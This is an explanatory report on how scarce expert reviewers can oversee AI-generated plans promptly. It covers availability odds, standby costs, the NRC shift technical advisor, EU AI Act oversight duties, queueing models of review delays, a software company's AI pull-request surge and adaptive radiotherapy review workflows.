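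AI developers draw experts away by paying more. In 2024 the EU's new AI Office was trying to fill dozens of technical posts, and a junior technologist with a master's degree could expect between $65,000 and $80,000 a year. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States, told Marketplace that the young graduates he wanted might get a couple of hundred thousand dollars from an AI company in Silicon Valley. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about $100 an hour, compared with $33 to $40 at the EU. These salaries are for people near the start of their careers. A leading specialist would cost more, and could reasonably ask for a higher rate still to work at short notice.

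Developers pay outside evaluators under contract and sometimes in kind. Hatheway notes, for example, that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would prefer companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would make evaluators less dependent on the company they are judging. It would increase the number of evaluators only if it paid well enough to attract people who now work elsewhere.

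### The odds that somebody is free

Suppose each of the water company's six specialists has a one-in-five chance of getting free before eleven, and their calendars are independent of each other. The chance that all six are busy is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so at least one is free 74% of the time. More generally, if there are *n* specialists and each is free with probability *q*:

P(at least one free) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

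P(at least two free) = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

The last term in the second formula is the chance that exactly one specialist is free. For the six specialists, that chance is 39%, so the company can find two reviewers only 34% of the time.

| Specialists in the pool | At least one free (q = 0.2) | At least two free (q = 0.2) | At least one free (q = 0.6) | At least two free (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
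| 3 | 49% | 10% | 94% | 65% |
| 6 | 74% | 34% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 14 | 96% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At short notice, the company needs 14 people on its list to be 95% sure of one reviewer and 22 to be 95% sure of two. The first few additions to the list help most, because an extra name only makes a difference when everyone else is busy. The company began with 40 candidates and ended up with three, so it may not be able to find 22 suitable people.

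Giving specialists more notice helps more than adding people to the list. If the company can wait until tomorrow, and this raises each specialist's chance of being free to 0.6, the original six can supply two reviewers 96% of the time. That is slightly better than 22 people at short notice. Booking review sessions in advance has much the same effect, but the company can't do this for unexpected events such as a contamination.

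The odds are worse if the two reviewers need different skills. Suppose three of the six are hydraulic engineers, the other three are microbiologists, and the plan needs one of each. At short notice each group has someone available 49% of the time, so the company finds a pair only 24% of the time, compared with 34% if any two of the six would do. OpenAI presumably faces the same difficulty in pairing biologists with red teamers.

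All these figures leave out any delay from other plans already waiting for a specialist.

### Busy at the same time

Specialists in a narrow field tend to be busy at the same time. They go to the same conferences, and many take their holidays in the same weeks of August. A crisis that requires an urgent plan may also occupy the people who could judge it, as when a flood contaminates a reservoir and breaks several water mains on the same night. A major AI release can lead several organisations to seek the same testers in the same week.

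Suppose that one day in ten is a bad day, when each specialist has only a 2% chance of being free. On other days the chance is 22%, so the average is still 20%. If calendars were independent, a pool of 14 would include at least one free specialist 96% of the time. With bad days, it does so 97% of the time on ordinary days but only 25% of the time on bad ones, or 90% overall. The company would need 35 people to get back to 95%, and even then it would find nobody on about half of the bad days.

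The average is also misleading if urgent plans tend to arrive on bad days. If half of them do, the pool of 14 has someone free for only 61% of urgent plans. An organisation that measures availability by ringing its specialists on a quiet day will get a figure that is much too high. Checking who could have come to past emergencies would give a better estimate, though there may have been too few emergencies for it to be more than rough.

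A company may also have fewer specialists available than its list suggests. If three neighbouring water companies list the same six specialists, each may think it has six, but a contaminated river could make all three call on the same morning. One remedy is to recruit people who are busy at different times, for instance because they work in another time zone or in a branch of the industry with a different busy season. Two such people may be more useful to the company than five colleagues from the same institute.

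### What a review costs the specialist

A half-hour review can take much more than half an hour from a specialist's other work. If an engineer leaves a pressure test two hours in and has to start it again, she loses two and a half hours, plus the time she needs to refocus. A manager who sees only the half hour on the invoice will call her too often.

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, describes what happens when review becomes a large part of an expert's job. The account is informal, based on an industry panel about generative AI and conversations with organisations rather than systematic interviews. In these organisations, people who are good at prompting an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even in a field they don't know. They send it to an expert for a "sanity check", and the expert spends hours reading,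 correcting and rewriting it.

Authors used to do about 80% of the work on such a document and reviewers about 20%, but Tate and Yang say that the proportions have now reversed. This could happen without each review taking any longer. If an author once spent eight hours on a report and a reviewer two, and the author now needs only half an hour, the reviewer's share rises to 80% while she still spends two hours. The strain in that case would come from the number of reports, since an author who used to write one a day could now send her several in a morning.

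Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let work through. Tate and Yang also heard of burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among these experts. Organisations may replace those who resign with junior colleagues who trust AI-generated work more and sign it off faster. Some are also hiring fewer juniors. Overloading today's specialists could therefore reduce the number available in ten years, though a panel and some conversations can't show how common this is.

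A reviewer who approves a plan in a rush could also lose her reputation and, in some professions, her licence. In Tate and Yang's summary, responsibility for an AI tool's output most often falls on the organisation that uses it, and sometimes on the vendor or whoever supplied faulty data, but the reviewer still gives the final endorsement.

In the earlier example, which uses an invented miss-rate curve, 30 of every 100 plans arrive with a serious fault. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each plan catches 9.8 of the faulty ones and approves the other 90.2 plans, 20.2 of which have a serious fault. More than one in five of her approvals would be wrong. If she spent an hour on each plan, about one in six would still be wrong.

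Rushed patent examiners tended to approve applications, because approval needed almost no justification. A specialist who is personally liable may instead refuse a sound plan or stop answering the phone. The company can make it easier for her to say yes by promising to cover her legal costs and letting her sign only for the parts she has checked.

### Paying for someone to be ready

The company can instead pay specialists to be on standby. Covering one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them, so each post needs five people, or six if they spend a tenth of their time on training. That is far fewer than the 14 people the company would otherwise need to call, but it has to pay the standby specialists for all of their time.

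Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock at $100 an hour costs $876,000 a year in pay alone. If one urgent plan arrives each week and takes two hours to review, the people on duty spend 1.2% of their time reviewing, and each review costs almost $17,000. That may be worth spending to review a plan that could poison a city, but not one that might delay roadworks.

A *retainer*, a fee for staying within reach, is cheaper. If the company pays specialists $25 an hour to keep a telephone nearby and be ready to start work, the cost falls to about $4,200 per plan, plus pay for the review. A specialist on standby can sleep or catch up on paperwork, but she can't go down a shaft or begin a test that she couldn't leave, so standby displaces some of her work even when nobody calls.

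Reviewers also lose skill when they are idle. If one plan a week needs review and five reviewers share the rota, each reviews about ten plans a year, of which perhaps three contain a serious fault. Exercises with planted faults would keep them in practice and fill some of the waiting time, as would ordinary work on the same network, provided they can put it down at once. It is harder to decide how much other work they can take on and still be available.

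### The shift technical advisor

The US nuclear industry has decades of experience with this trade-off. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required every plant to have a *shift technical advisor*, an engineer who can diagnose abnormal events and advise the control room supervisor.

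In a letter to all operating plants on 30 October 1979, *Discussion Of Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements*, the NRC clarified that the advisor had to be available "in the control room, within 10 minutes of being summoned". The NRC concluded that she should therefore be on site, but she could be on duty for longer than one shift and could even sleep, as long as she could still arrive in ten minutes. She needed a degree in science or engineering, or its equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. She was not to operate the controls or supervise the operators, which left her free to think about what was going wrong.

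The rules also gave the advisor useful work between emergencies. The NRC (1979) wanted people on site to assess accidents and operating experience, and preferred to have the same person do both. An advisor who routinely studies how the plant has been running is less idle, keeps her knowledge fresh, and should need less explanation in an emergency.

Independence was harder to arrange. The NRC had wanted advisors to be clearly separate from the plant's commercial operation, so that money would not distract them from safety. It then decided that independence from the operations staff was desirable but not necessary, provided the job description made the dedication to safety clear. But it barred the shift supervisor's immediate boss from the post, presumably because a supervisor would find it hard to ignore his boss's advice.

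Plants had to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980, about two months after the October letter, but the advisors had another year to complete their training. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety doubted that every plant could find enough qualified people in time to cover three shifts, seven days a week. It suggested that any plant that couldn't should propose a temporary alternative.

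In 1986 the NRC encouraged plants to combine the post with that of a senior reactor operator, who would be on shift anyway. This avoids paying for an idle specialist, and the person in the post knows what has happened that day, but she also has operating duties in an emergency.

By 1993 NRC staff had found problems with some of the dedicated advisors too, according to NRC's *Issue 175*. At 20 of the 79 sites that used them, the advisor was only on call, and the staff doubted that on-call advisors could keep up with the condition of the plant. An advisor who arrives in ten minutes but needs another twenty to learn which pumps are out of service meets the response-time rule but is little help in the first half hour. Some plants had also given advisors another job during an emergency, such as handling communications or leading the fire brigade, and an advisor who is leading the fire brigade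 can't advise at all.

The NRC then examined staffing more broadly, including a detailed survey of seven plants. It found that plants had no systematic process for deciding how many people they needed, and that they usually had more staff than the legal minimum but were under pressure to cut costs. It kept monitoring staffing but set no new requirements. Its guidance for a newer set of reactor rules, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, provides for "available engineering expertise in lieu of a dedicated shift technical advisor". An applicant has to describe how the staff on shift will get engineering help in all plant conditions.

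Embedding evaluators in AI companies would have some of the same advantages as keeping an engineer on site. They could already have access to confidential material and know the current work when a question comes up. But they would also work every day among the people they judge, so an AI company would have to protect their independence more firmly than the NRC did. A group of experts is considering embedded evaluators for California and will report in November 2026.

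### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act specifies what overseers must be able to do, but not how quickly they must respond. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

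The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The list includes safety components in the water supply, so the water company may have to comply from December 2027 if its planning system counts as a safety component.

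The Act lets organisations decide how to staff this oversight. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time and enough colleagues, but the Act doesn't quantify either.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation using a system that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for the police and border authorities. An organisation that relied on six specialists, each free a fifth of the time, could get both confirmations promptly in about one case in three.

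## How queues force a choice between thorough and prompt review

An engineer who is on duty, qualified and willing to help may still not get to the water company's plan before eleven because other plans reached her first. How long a new plan waits depends on how many plans arrive, how long she spends on each, and how much time she has for reviewing. The more thoroughly she reviews one plan, the longer the plans behind it wait.

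### The capacity condition

Naito states the basic limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Here *V* is the number of plans that arrive in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each plan needs at the required depth, and *C* is the total reviewer time available in that period. Suppose an office receives 30 plans a week, each needs two hours of review, and its reviewers have 40 hours between them. Reviewing every plan at the required depth would take 60 hours, so the office can leave ten plans unreviewed or cut each review to 80 minutes.

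Naito's *L* includes the time a reviewer needs to read, to work out what kind of claim she is looking at (such as a fact or an inference), and to respond, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection or revising a treatment plan. An office that times only the reading will overestimate its capacity.

AI systems can make *V* grow quickly, and hiring may not keep up. If the total load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' hours postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. But Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents. A water company decides how often to ask an AI system for a plan, so it can also limit *V*.

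Meeting the condition isn't enough when plans are urgent. The office with 60 expert hours and 600 six-minute reviews meets it exactly, but only if its experts always have a plan to review. If plans arrive at irregular times, the experts will sometimes be idle, and they can't save that time for when twenty plans arrive at once.

### Why waits grow long before capacity runs out

*Utilization* is the share of reviewers' duty time that reviews take up, or *V* × *L* divided by *C*. Plans wait because they arrive in clusters and because some reviews take longer than others. High utilization alone doesn't make them wait. If a plan arrived exactly every two hours and took exactly 1.8 hours to review, the expert would be busy 90% of the time, but no plan would wait.

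The expert's spare time determines how quickly she recovers from a cluster of plans. Suppose three plans are waiting and new ones arrive every two hours on average. If reviews average one hour, she has three hours of work waiting, and new plans add half an hour of work every hour. The backlog shrinks by half an hour per hour, so she clears it in about six hours. If reviews average 1.8 hours, the same three plans are 5.4 hours of work, and the backlog shrinks by only six minutes per hour. Clearing it takes about 54 hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before she finishes.

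The table below gives the long-run results for an invented case. Plans arrive at random, averaging 0.5 per duty hour, and one expert reviews them in order of arrival. Her review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. The miss rates come from the invented curve for the earlier case, in which 30% of plans arrive with a serious fault.

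| Average review | Utilization | Mean wait before review starts | Plans that wait over two hours to start | Plans with a verdict within two hours | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 hour | 18% | 63% | 14.2% |
| 1.5 hours | 75% | 4.5 hours | 54% | 28% | 10.6% |
| 1.8 hours | 90% | 16.2 hours | 81% | 11% | 9.1% |

All three rows meet the capacity condition. Going from 1.5 to 1.8 hours catches about 1.4 more faulty plans in every 100, but adds nearly 12 hours to the average wait. An office with a week to decide might accept the longer wait, but the water company can't because it has less than two hours.

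The miss rates in the table are based on every plan getting the average review time. That is reasonable if the short reviews go to simple plans. If some plans get ten minutes and others three hours by luck, the miss rates would be 17.5%, 15.0% and 13.9%, because extra time helps a long review less than it would have helped a short one.

When decisions have a deadline, more thorough reviews can let more faulty plans through. Suppose every decision is due two hours after the plan arrives, and plans without a verdict by then go ahead unchecked. With one-hour reviews, about 20% of all plans go ahead with an undetected serious fault. The figure rises to 24% with 1.5-hour reviews and 28% with 1.8-hour reviews, which is hardly better than no review. The best average review time is about 45 minutes, which gives 19%. These figures are rough because they assume that the expert keeps reviewing plans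 whose deadline has passed, and that a plan with a long review is as likely to get its verdict in time as one with a short review. But they show why an office shouldn't choose its review depth from the miss rate alone.

The time available for review may also be limited by how long people can still undo an action without added cost. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for controlling AI agents while they run, calls this period the action's reversibility window and ties the time allowed for a human response to it.

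### Sharing one queue

Two experts can review more promptly if they share a queue. In the invented case, plans wait an average of 4.5 hours for an expert who spends 1.5 hours on each. If two offices each have one such expert and receive as many plans as in that case, they can combine their queues so that each plan goes to whichever expert is free first. The average wait then falls to 1.9 hours, and the share of plans that wait more than two hours falls from 54% to 33%. The experts work as many hours as before, and each plan gets as much attention.

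Sharing a queue shortens the wait because, with separate queues, one expert may have nothing to do while three plans wait for the other. Four experts sharing four times the plans would cut the mean wait further, to about 46 minutes.

This works only if each expert can judge every plan, so a hydraulic engineer and a microbiologist can't share a queue if neither can do the other's work. An expert who receives a plan for an unfamiliar network also has to learn its constraints first, which increases *L* and can cancel the gain. If one office has mostly ten-minute plans and the other mostly three-hour ones, a shared queue can leave the short plans waiting behind the long ones.

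Sharing a queue may also change how experts behave. *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services* analyses services where more time with a customer means better quality. Workers who share a queue may speed up to serve more customers, and the loss of quality can leave both customers and workers worse off. The paper proposes that workers also share part of their performance bonuses. This problem is more likely in an office that pays its experts per verdict than in one that pays by the hour.

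### Why a few long reviews matter

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate waits with a classical formula from the 1930s, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. For one reviewer who handles tasks that arrive at random, it is:

mean wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × m

Here ρ (rho) is the utilization, not the coincident-failure ratio that shares its symbol, and *m* is the average time per task. At 50%, 75% and 90% utilization, the first factor is 1, 3 and 9, which accounts for most of the growth in the table. The middle factor depends on *c²*, the variance of the task times divided by the square of their average. For exponentially distributed times, *c²* is 1, so the middle factor is also 1. If every review took exactly 1.5 hours, *c²* would be zero and the mean wait would be 2.25 hours instead of 4.5. An office can therefore shorten its queue without reducing the average review time, by making the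 longest reviews less common.

AI drafts may make the time each task takes more variable. A reviewer typically checks a draft quickly, but occasionally she misses an error, and the work comes back later and takes far longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back for repairs that average a little over two hours. Using AI drafts reduces the average human time to 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%, but raises *c²*, the measure of variability, from 0.10 to 1.25.

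With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI drafts, even though the reviewer spends less time on each task with AI drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. When the queue is busier, the time saved matters more than the added variation in time per task. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the mean wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI drafts. In this example, AI drafts give the shorter wait once more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

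If people already have more work than they can do by hand, the first thing to find out is whether AI drafts reduce the work at all. Bartolucci and Vivo's condition is that review time plus expected rework must be less than the time needed to do the task by hand:

r + p(r) × μ < h

As before, *r* is the review time, *p(r)* is the miss rate, μ is the average rework after a missed error, and *h* is the time needed by hand. The formula leaves out the time an AI system needs to write the draft because that time uses no human attention. A system that writes a plan in four minutes instead of forty doesn't reduce the expert's workload unless its plans are also easier to check or need fewer repairs.

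Suppose the water company's engineer needs three hours to write a rerouting plan herself, including any later corrections. Reviewing the AI's plan takes her one hour, with a miss rate of 14.2%. The AI saves her time if a missed fault takes her less than about 14 hours to fix. If it takes 20 hours, using the AI takes her 3.8 hours per plan on average. A longer review lowers that average slightly, but never below about 3.6 hours, so she would save time by writing the plans herself. She might still have other reasons to use the AI, such as getting a first version before a deadline.

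AI can relieve an overloaded queue only if people use it for enough of the work. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand, one person can't keep up. If AI cuts the time to 0.85 hours per task, she has to use it for at least 61% of tasks to stop the queue from growing. In practice she needs to use it for somewhat more, because at exactly 61% she would have no spare time.

This calculation is easy to get wrong because someone else may have to do the rework. If a repair crew spends the night correcting a faulty valve setting, those hours won't appear on the engineer's timesheet, and the AI will seem to have saved more time than it did. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend following tasks after handoff to find out how much work comes back. Their paper presents a mathematical model with invented values, so it doesn't measure how often AI drafts lengthen real queues.

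### What a busy reviewer should skip

So far the expert has kept to the same average depth however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask what she should do if she can glance at a draft, judge its risk and then decide how long to spend on it. Every minute she spends delays the plans behind it, so she should review a draft only if its probability of containing an error is above a threshold:

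π* = θ / (κK)

θ (theta) is the cost of the delay caused by each hour of the reviewer's time, *K* is the loss from a missed error, and κ (kappa) is her verification skill. Suppose κ is 1 per hour and *K* is $20,000. On a quiet morning, when θ is $1,000 an hour, she should skip any plan with less than a 5% chance of an error and spend about 1.8 hours on one with a 30% chance. On a busy morning, when θ is $4,000 an hour, the threshold rises to 20% and she should spend only 24 minutes on the plan with a 30% chance.

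A reviewer who skips checks when the queue is long may therefore look complacent when she is making a sensible choice. If so, reminding her about automation bias won't help much, because she lacks time. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often also bring riskier work. In one of their calculations, making risky drafts more common increases congestion so much that the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, and the reviewer lets through drafts she would have checked in a calmer week.

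The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a faulty water plan would cost $20 million, the engineer should review any plan with more than a 0.02% chance of a fault, even on the busy morning, which in practice means every plan. The threshold is also useful only if she can estimate the risk at a glance, which is doubtful for plans whose main fault is an omission.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied much the same problem in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, before AI drafts became common. They modelled a person who runs a series of imperfect tests while other customers wait. She should keep testing until her estimate of the answer leaves a certain range. The range should narrow as the queue grows, so she settles for less certainty. Under some conditions it should also narrow with each test she runs. When there is congestion, she should sometimes rule against the test results,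 perhaps because her prior knowledge still favours the other answer and she doesn't have time for another test.

People seem to follow this rule poorly. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports laboratory experiments on decisions of this kind. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and further tests would have caused little delay, and too late when the queue was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy.

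This partly contradicts Bartolucci and Vivo's picture of reviewers who cut back sharply under pressure. Participants responded less to the queue than they should have, so a real reviewer might spend two hours on one interesting plan while five others miss their deadlines. An office could tell its reviewers how many plans are waiting and suggest a time limit for each queue length. However, the laboratory participants weren't leading specialists, and a specialist who has worked through many emergencies may be better at judging how long to spend on each plan.

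Bringing in more reviewers doesn't always make review faster. *Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models services whose quality improves with the time spent on each customer, and whose customers weigh quality, delay and price. In the model, prices rise and each provider becomes slower as more providers compete. If the same happened among firms that review AI plans, more firms would mean better reviews, but slower and more expensive ones. The result is about competing sellers and doesn't apply to a company that adds a second engineer to its own rota.

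### What happened at a software company

The best field evidence comes from software, where developers submit a code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the main code. Like a plan, a pull request can still be refused, but most are far less urgent than a plan to reroute a water supply.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

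There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Their workload probably more than doubled, since the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

In the capacity condition, *V* had risen about twice as fast as the number of reviewers, so either *L* had to fall or people had to spend more time reviewing. Mostly *L* fell. The share of pull requests that got any human review dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer dropped from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

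The waiting times fit the queueing account quite well. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first commit (a saved code change) to the end of the pull request. For the slowest tenth of pull requests, this time rose during 2025 to a peak of at least about 66 hours, then fell in 2026. It fell because more work bypassed substantive human review, not because reviewers had become faster. Among pull requests that did get such a review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026.

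The data don't show that review collapsed or that bad code flooded in. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell a little. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by nearly the same amount. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than busy repairing AI mistakes.

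These measures could easily miss a slower decline. A merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and many faults never lead to a revert. He and colleagues had no records of outages or of how hard the code had become to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that there may be hidden costs.

Reviewers may also have mainly dropped the checks that mattered least, as the threshold rule recommends. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) provides some support for this. In the typical software project it examined, almost every change got some review. Among projects that merged changes without review, the unreviewed share of agent-written changes was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type.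 This suggests that developers choose which of the agents' changes to review based on perceived risk, although it doesn't show whether their perceptions are accurate.

The evidence from other organisations is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in 224 organisations with AI-related projects, the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. A decline in review was much clearer among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, other people reviewed about half of these operators' pull requests. By the end of the study period, the rate had dropped below 30% across all projects, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

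Evidence is also mixed on whether AI-written changes take longer to review. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after accounting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because agents get narrower tasks. The like-for-like comparison is probably the better guide to *L*, but it comes from a single company.

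That company also chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in human review came from this policy and how much came from busy reviewers cutting back. Either way, a water company couldn't count on the same outcome. Developers can usually undo a bad code change, but a plan that sends contaminated water into homes may harm people within an hour.

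### Reviewers who have another job

The waits in the table are in duty hours and assume that the expert reviews whenever a plan is waiting, but many experts review plans only part of the time. If an engineer sets aside two hours a day for review, a mean wait of 4.5 duty hours is more than two days. Even with no other plan in the queue, a plan that arrives at a random time waits about ten hours on average for her next session to begin.

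Utilization can also be misleading. An engineer who spends 5% of her week on reviews has low utilization, so the formula predicts almost no wait. But she may spend the rest of the week on work she can't interrupt, such as a pressure test. Her main delay is then the time until she is free, and the earlier calculations of availability estimate that delay better than the queueing formula does. If a colleague calls her away mid-review, she'll also need time to find her place again, which makes *L* larger than it would be for a full-time reviewer.

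Plans may also arrive in clusters. A single storm can produce five urgent plans in an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for clustered arrivals that replaces the 1 in the middle factor with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the 4.5-hour wait grows to about 11 hours. The approximation still assumes a constant number of available reviewers, so it would underestimate the wait if the storm also kept the engineers busy.

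The formula also assumes that arrivals stay steady over a long period, which makes it too pessimistic. At 90% utilization, a queue that starts empty takes hundreds of duty hours to approach the long-run average the formula gives. An office that starts the morning with no backlog and is busy for one day won't see a mean wait of 16 hours. For a part-time panel, conditions may never stay the same long enough for the long-run average to apply.

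An office with part-time reviewers can get more useful figures from its own records. It can compare the arrival times of past urgent plans with the engineers' calendars and count how many plans the engineers would have finished reviewing before the deadline if each review had taken half an hour, an hour or two hours.

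## Radiotherapy: reviewing an AI's plan while the patient waits

Some radiotherapy departments already time their reviews closely, because specialists must approve a new computer-generated plan while the patient lies on the treatment table.

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming radiation at a tumour from several directions, often over 15 to 20 sessions. Traditionally, specialists make one plan from a scan taken before the first session and use it throughout. But the bladder and bowel change shape from day to day and can move the tumour, so the plan has to irradiate a margin of healthy tissue around it. In *online adaptive radiotherapy*, staff scan the patient again at each session. AI software outlines the organs on the new scan, a program calculates a dose plan to fit them, and, while the patient waits on the treatment table, specialists decide whether to use it.

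The specialists chose the dose, the target and the limits for each organ before the course began, so in those few minutes they only have to judge how the new plan applies these choices to the day's anatomy. They can also fall back on the original plan, which the software recalculates for the new scan, but this is often a poor substitute. *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer* reports 510 sessions, and in 363 of them the original plan would have covered too little of the target around the uterus. Staff chose the new plan in 99.4% of sessions, on average about 17 minutes after the first scan.

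The patient's bladder keeps filling while staff review the plan. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues, 2025) compared the first scan of each session with a second one taken just before treatment. Each extra minute between the two scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the target area by about 1.1, so ten extra minutes would multiply them by about 2.6. A longer review therefore makes the plan less accurate. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) lists first-year irregularities at another hospital, including a patient who emptied their bladder against instructions because the wait was too long.

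### Who checks what

Three professions share the review. Radiation therapists, whom some hospitals call technologists or radiographers, position the patient and run the machine. Radiation oncologists are the doctors responsible for the treatment, and medical physicists check that the machine will deliver the intended dose.

At the Charité hospital in Berlin, where Kalinauskaite's team works, the software first outlines the organs that help determine where the target is, such as the bladder and rectum. A therapist checks these outlines and corrects them if necessary. The software then works out the target, which is the volume that must receive the prescribed dose, and an oncologist checks it. The software starts calculating the new plan during this check, but has to start again if the oncologist changes anything.

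Staff then choose between the new plan and the original one, using dose limits set in advance. A second program recalculates the dose independently, and the therapists take another scan to see whether anything has moved. Treatment starts only when an oncologist and a physicist have both approved the plan. The median session took 24 minutes, including three for checking the organs, three for checking the target and six for choosing a plan.

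Other hospitals divide the work differently. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a physicist or dosimetrist (a planning specialist) corrects the organ outlines, and a physician checks them. In *Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, Lamb, Cao and colleagues (2017) list a different reviewer for every step and recommend that the planner and physician check each other's work as they go, to catch mistakes made in a hurry.

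### Junior physicians first

*Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation for CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hospitals could adapt plans on ordinary treatment machines, whose scans are usually too poor for planning. The software turns such a scan into a clearer synthetic image in about half a minute and outlines the organs in about another minute. The researchers developed it with images from 120 prostate cancer patients at a Beijing hospital and tested it on 21 others. Physicians needed an average of 12.5 minutes to review and correct the AI's outlines, compared with 69.5 minutes to draw them by hand.

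A junior physician went through each scan slice by slice and corrected outlines that were more than a millimetre off. A senior physician then made the final check. The researchers chose this arrangement because senior physicians are often busy, but they think a senior physician working alone would have been quicker.

Having a junior physician correct the outlines first may still be a good use of scarce expertise. Suppose a senior physician could do the whole review alone in ten minutes, but needs only three after a junior's corrections. The patient waits two and a half minutes longer, and the senior physician has seven more minutes for other patients. The patient would wait even longer if the senior physician weren't free when the junior finished. The paper gives only a combined time for both physicians, so it doesn't show how much senior time the hospital saved.

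Feng and colleagues estimate that a whole session would take about 19 minutes, which looks too low. The times they give for the individual steps add up to 20 minutes if the original plan is still good enough, and 30 if the patient needs a new one. Since 14 of the 21 patients needed a new plan, the average should be nearer 27 minutes.

The AI outlined some organs much better than others. Overlap with the physicians' corrected outlines, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.95 for the bladder but only 0.24 for the small intestine. Review time fell from about 15 minutes to under ten as the physicians got used to the AI's style. The paper treats this as a gain in efficiency, but it might partly be automation bias, and planting errors in the outlines would have helped distinguish the two. The study used old scans, one session per patient, so no patient was waiting during the review.

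### Correcting the organs before the target

The Berlin trial tested a way to leave physicians less to correct. It followed 34 prostate cancer patients through 613 sessions and compared three workflows. In the first, therapists checked the bladder and rectum before the software worked out the target. The second added the prostate, and the third also added the seminal vesicles and, in most cases, the small bowel.

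| Organs therapists checked first | Sessions in which physicians corrected the target | Median time for therapists' organ check | Median time for physicians' target check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 61% | 2.2 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Three | 51% | 3.7 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Five | 11% | 4.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Moving from two organs to five saved physicians about three minutes per session but added about two minutes for therapists. Total session time did not change significantly, so the benefit was a shift in review time from physicians to therapists.

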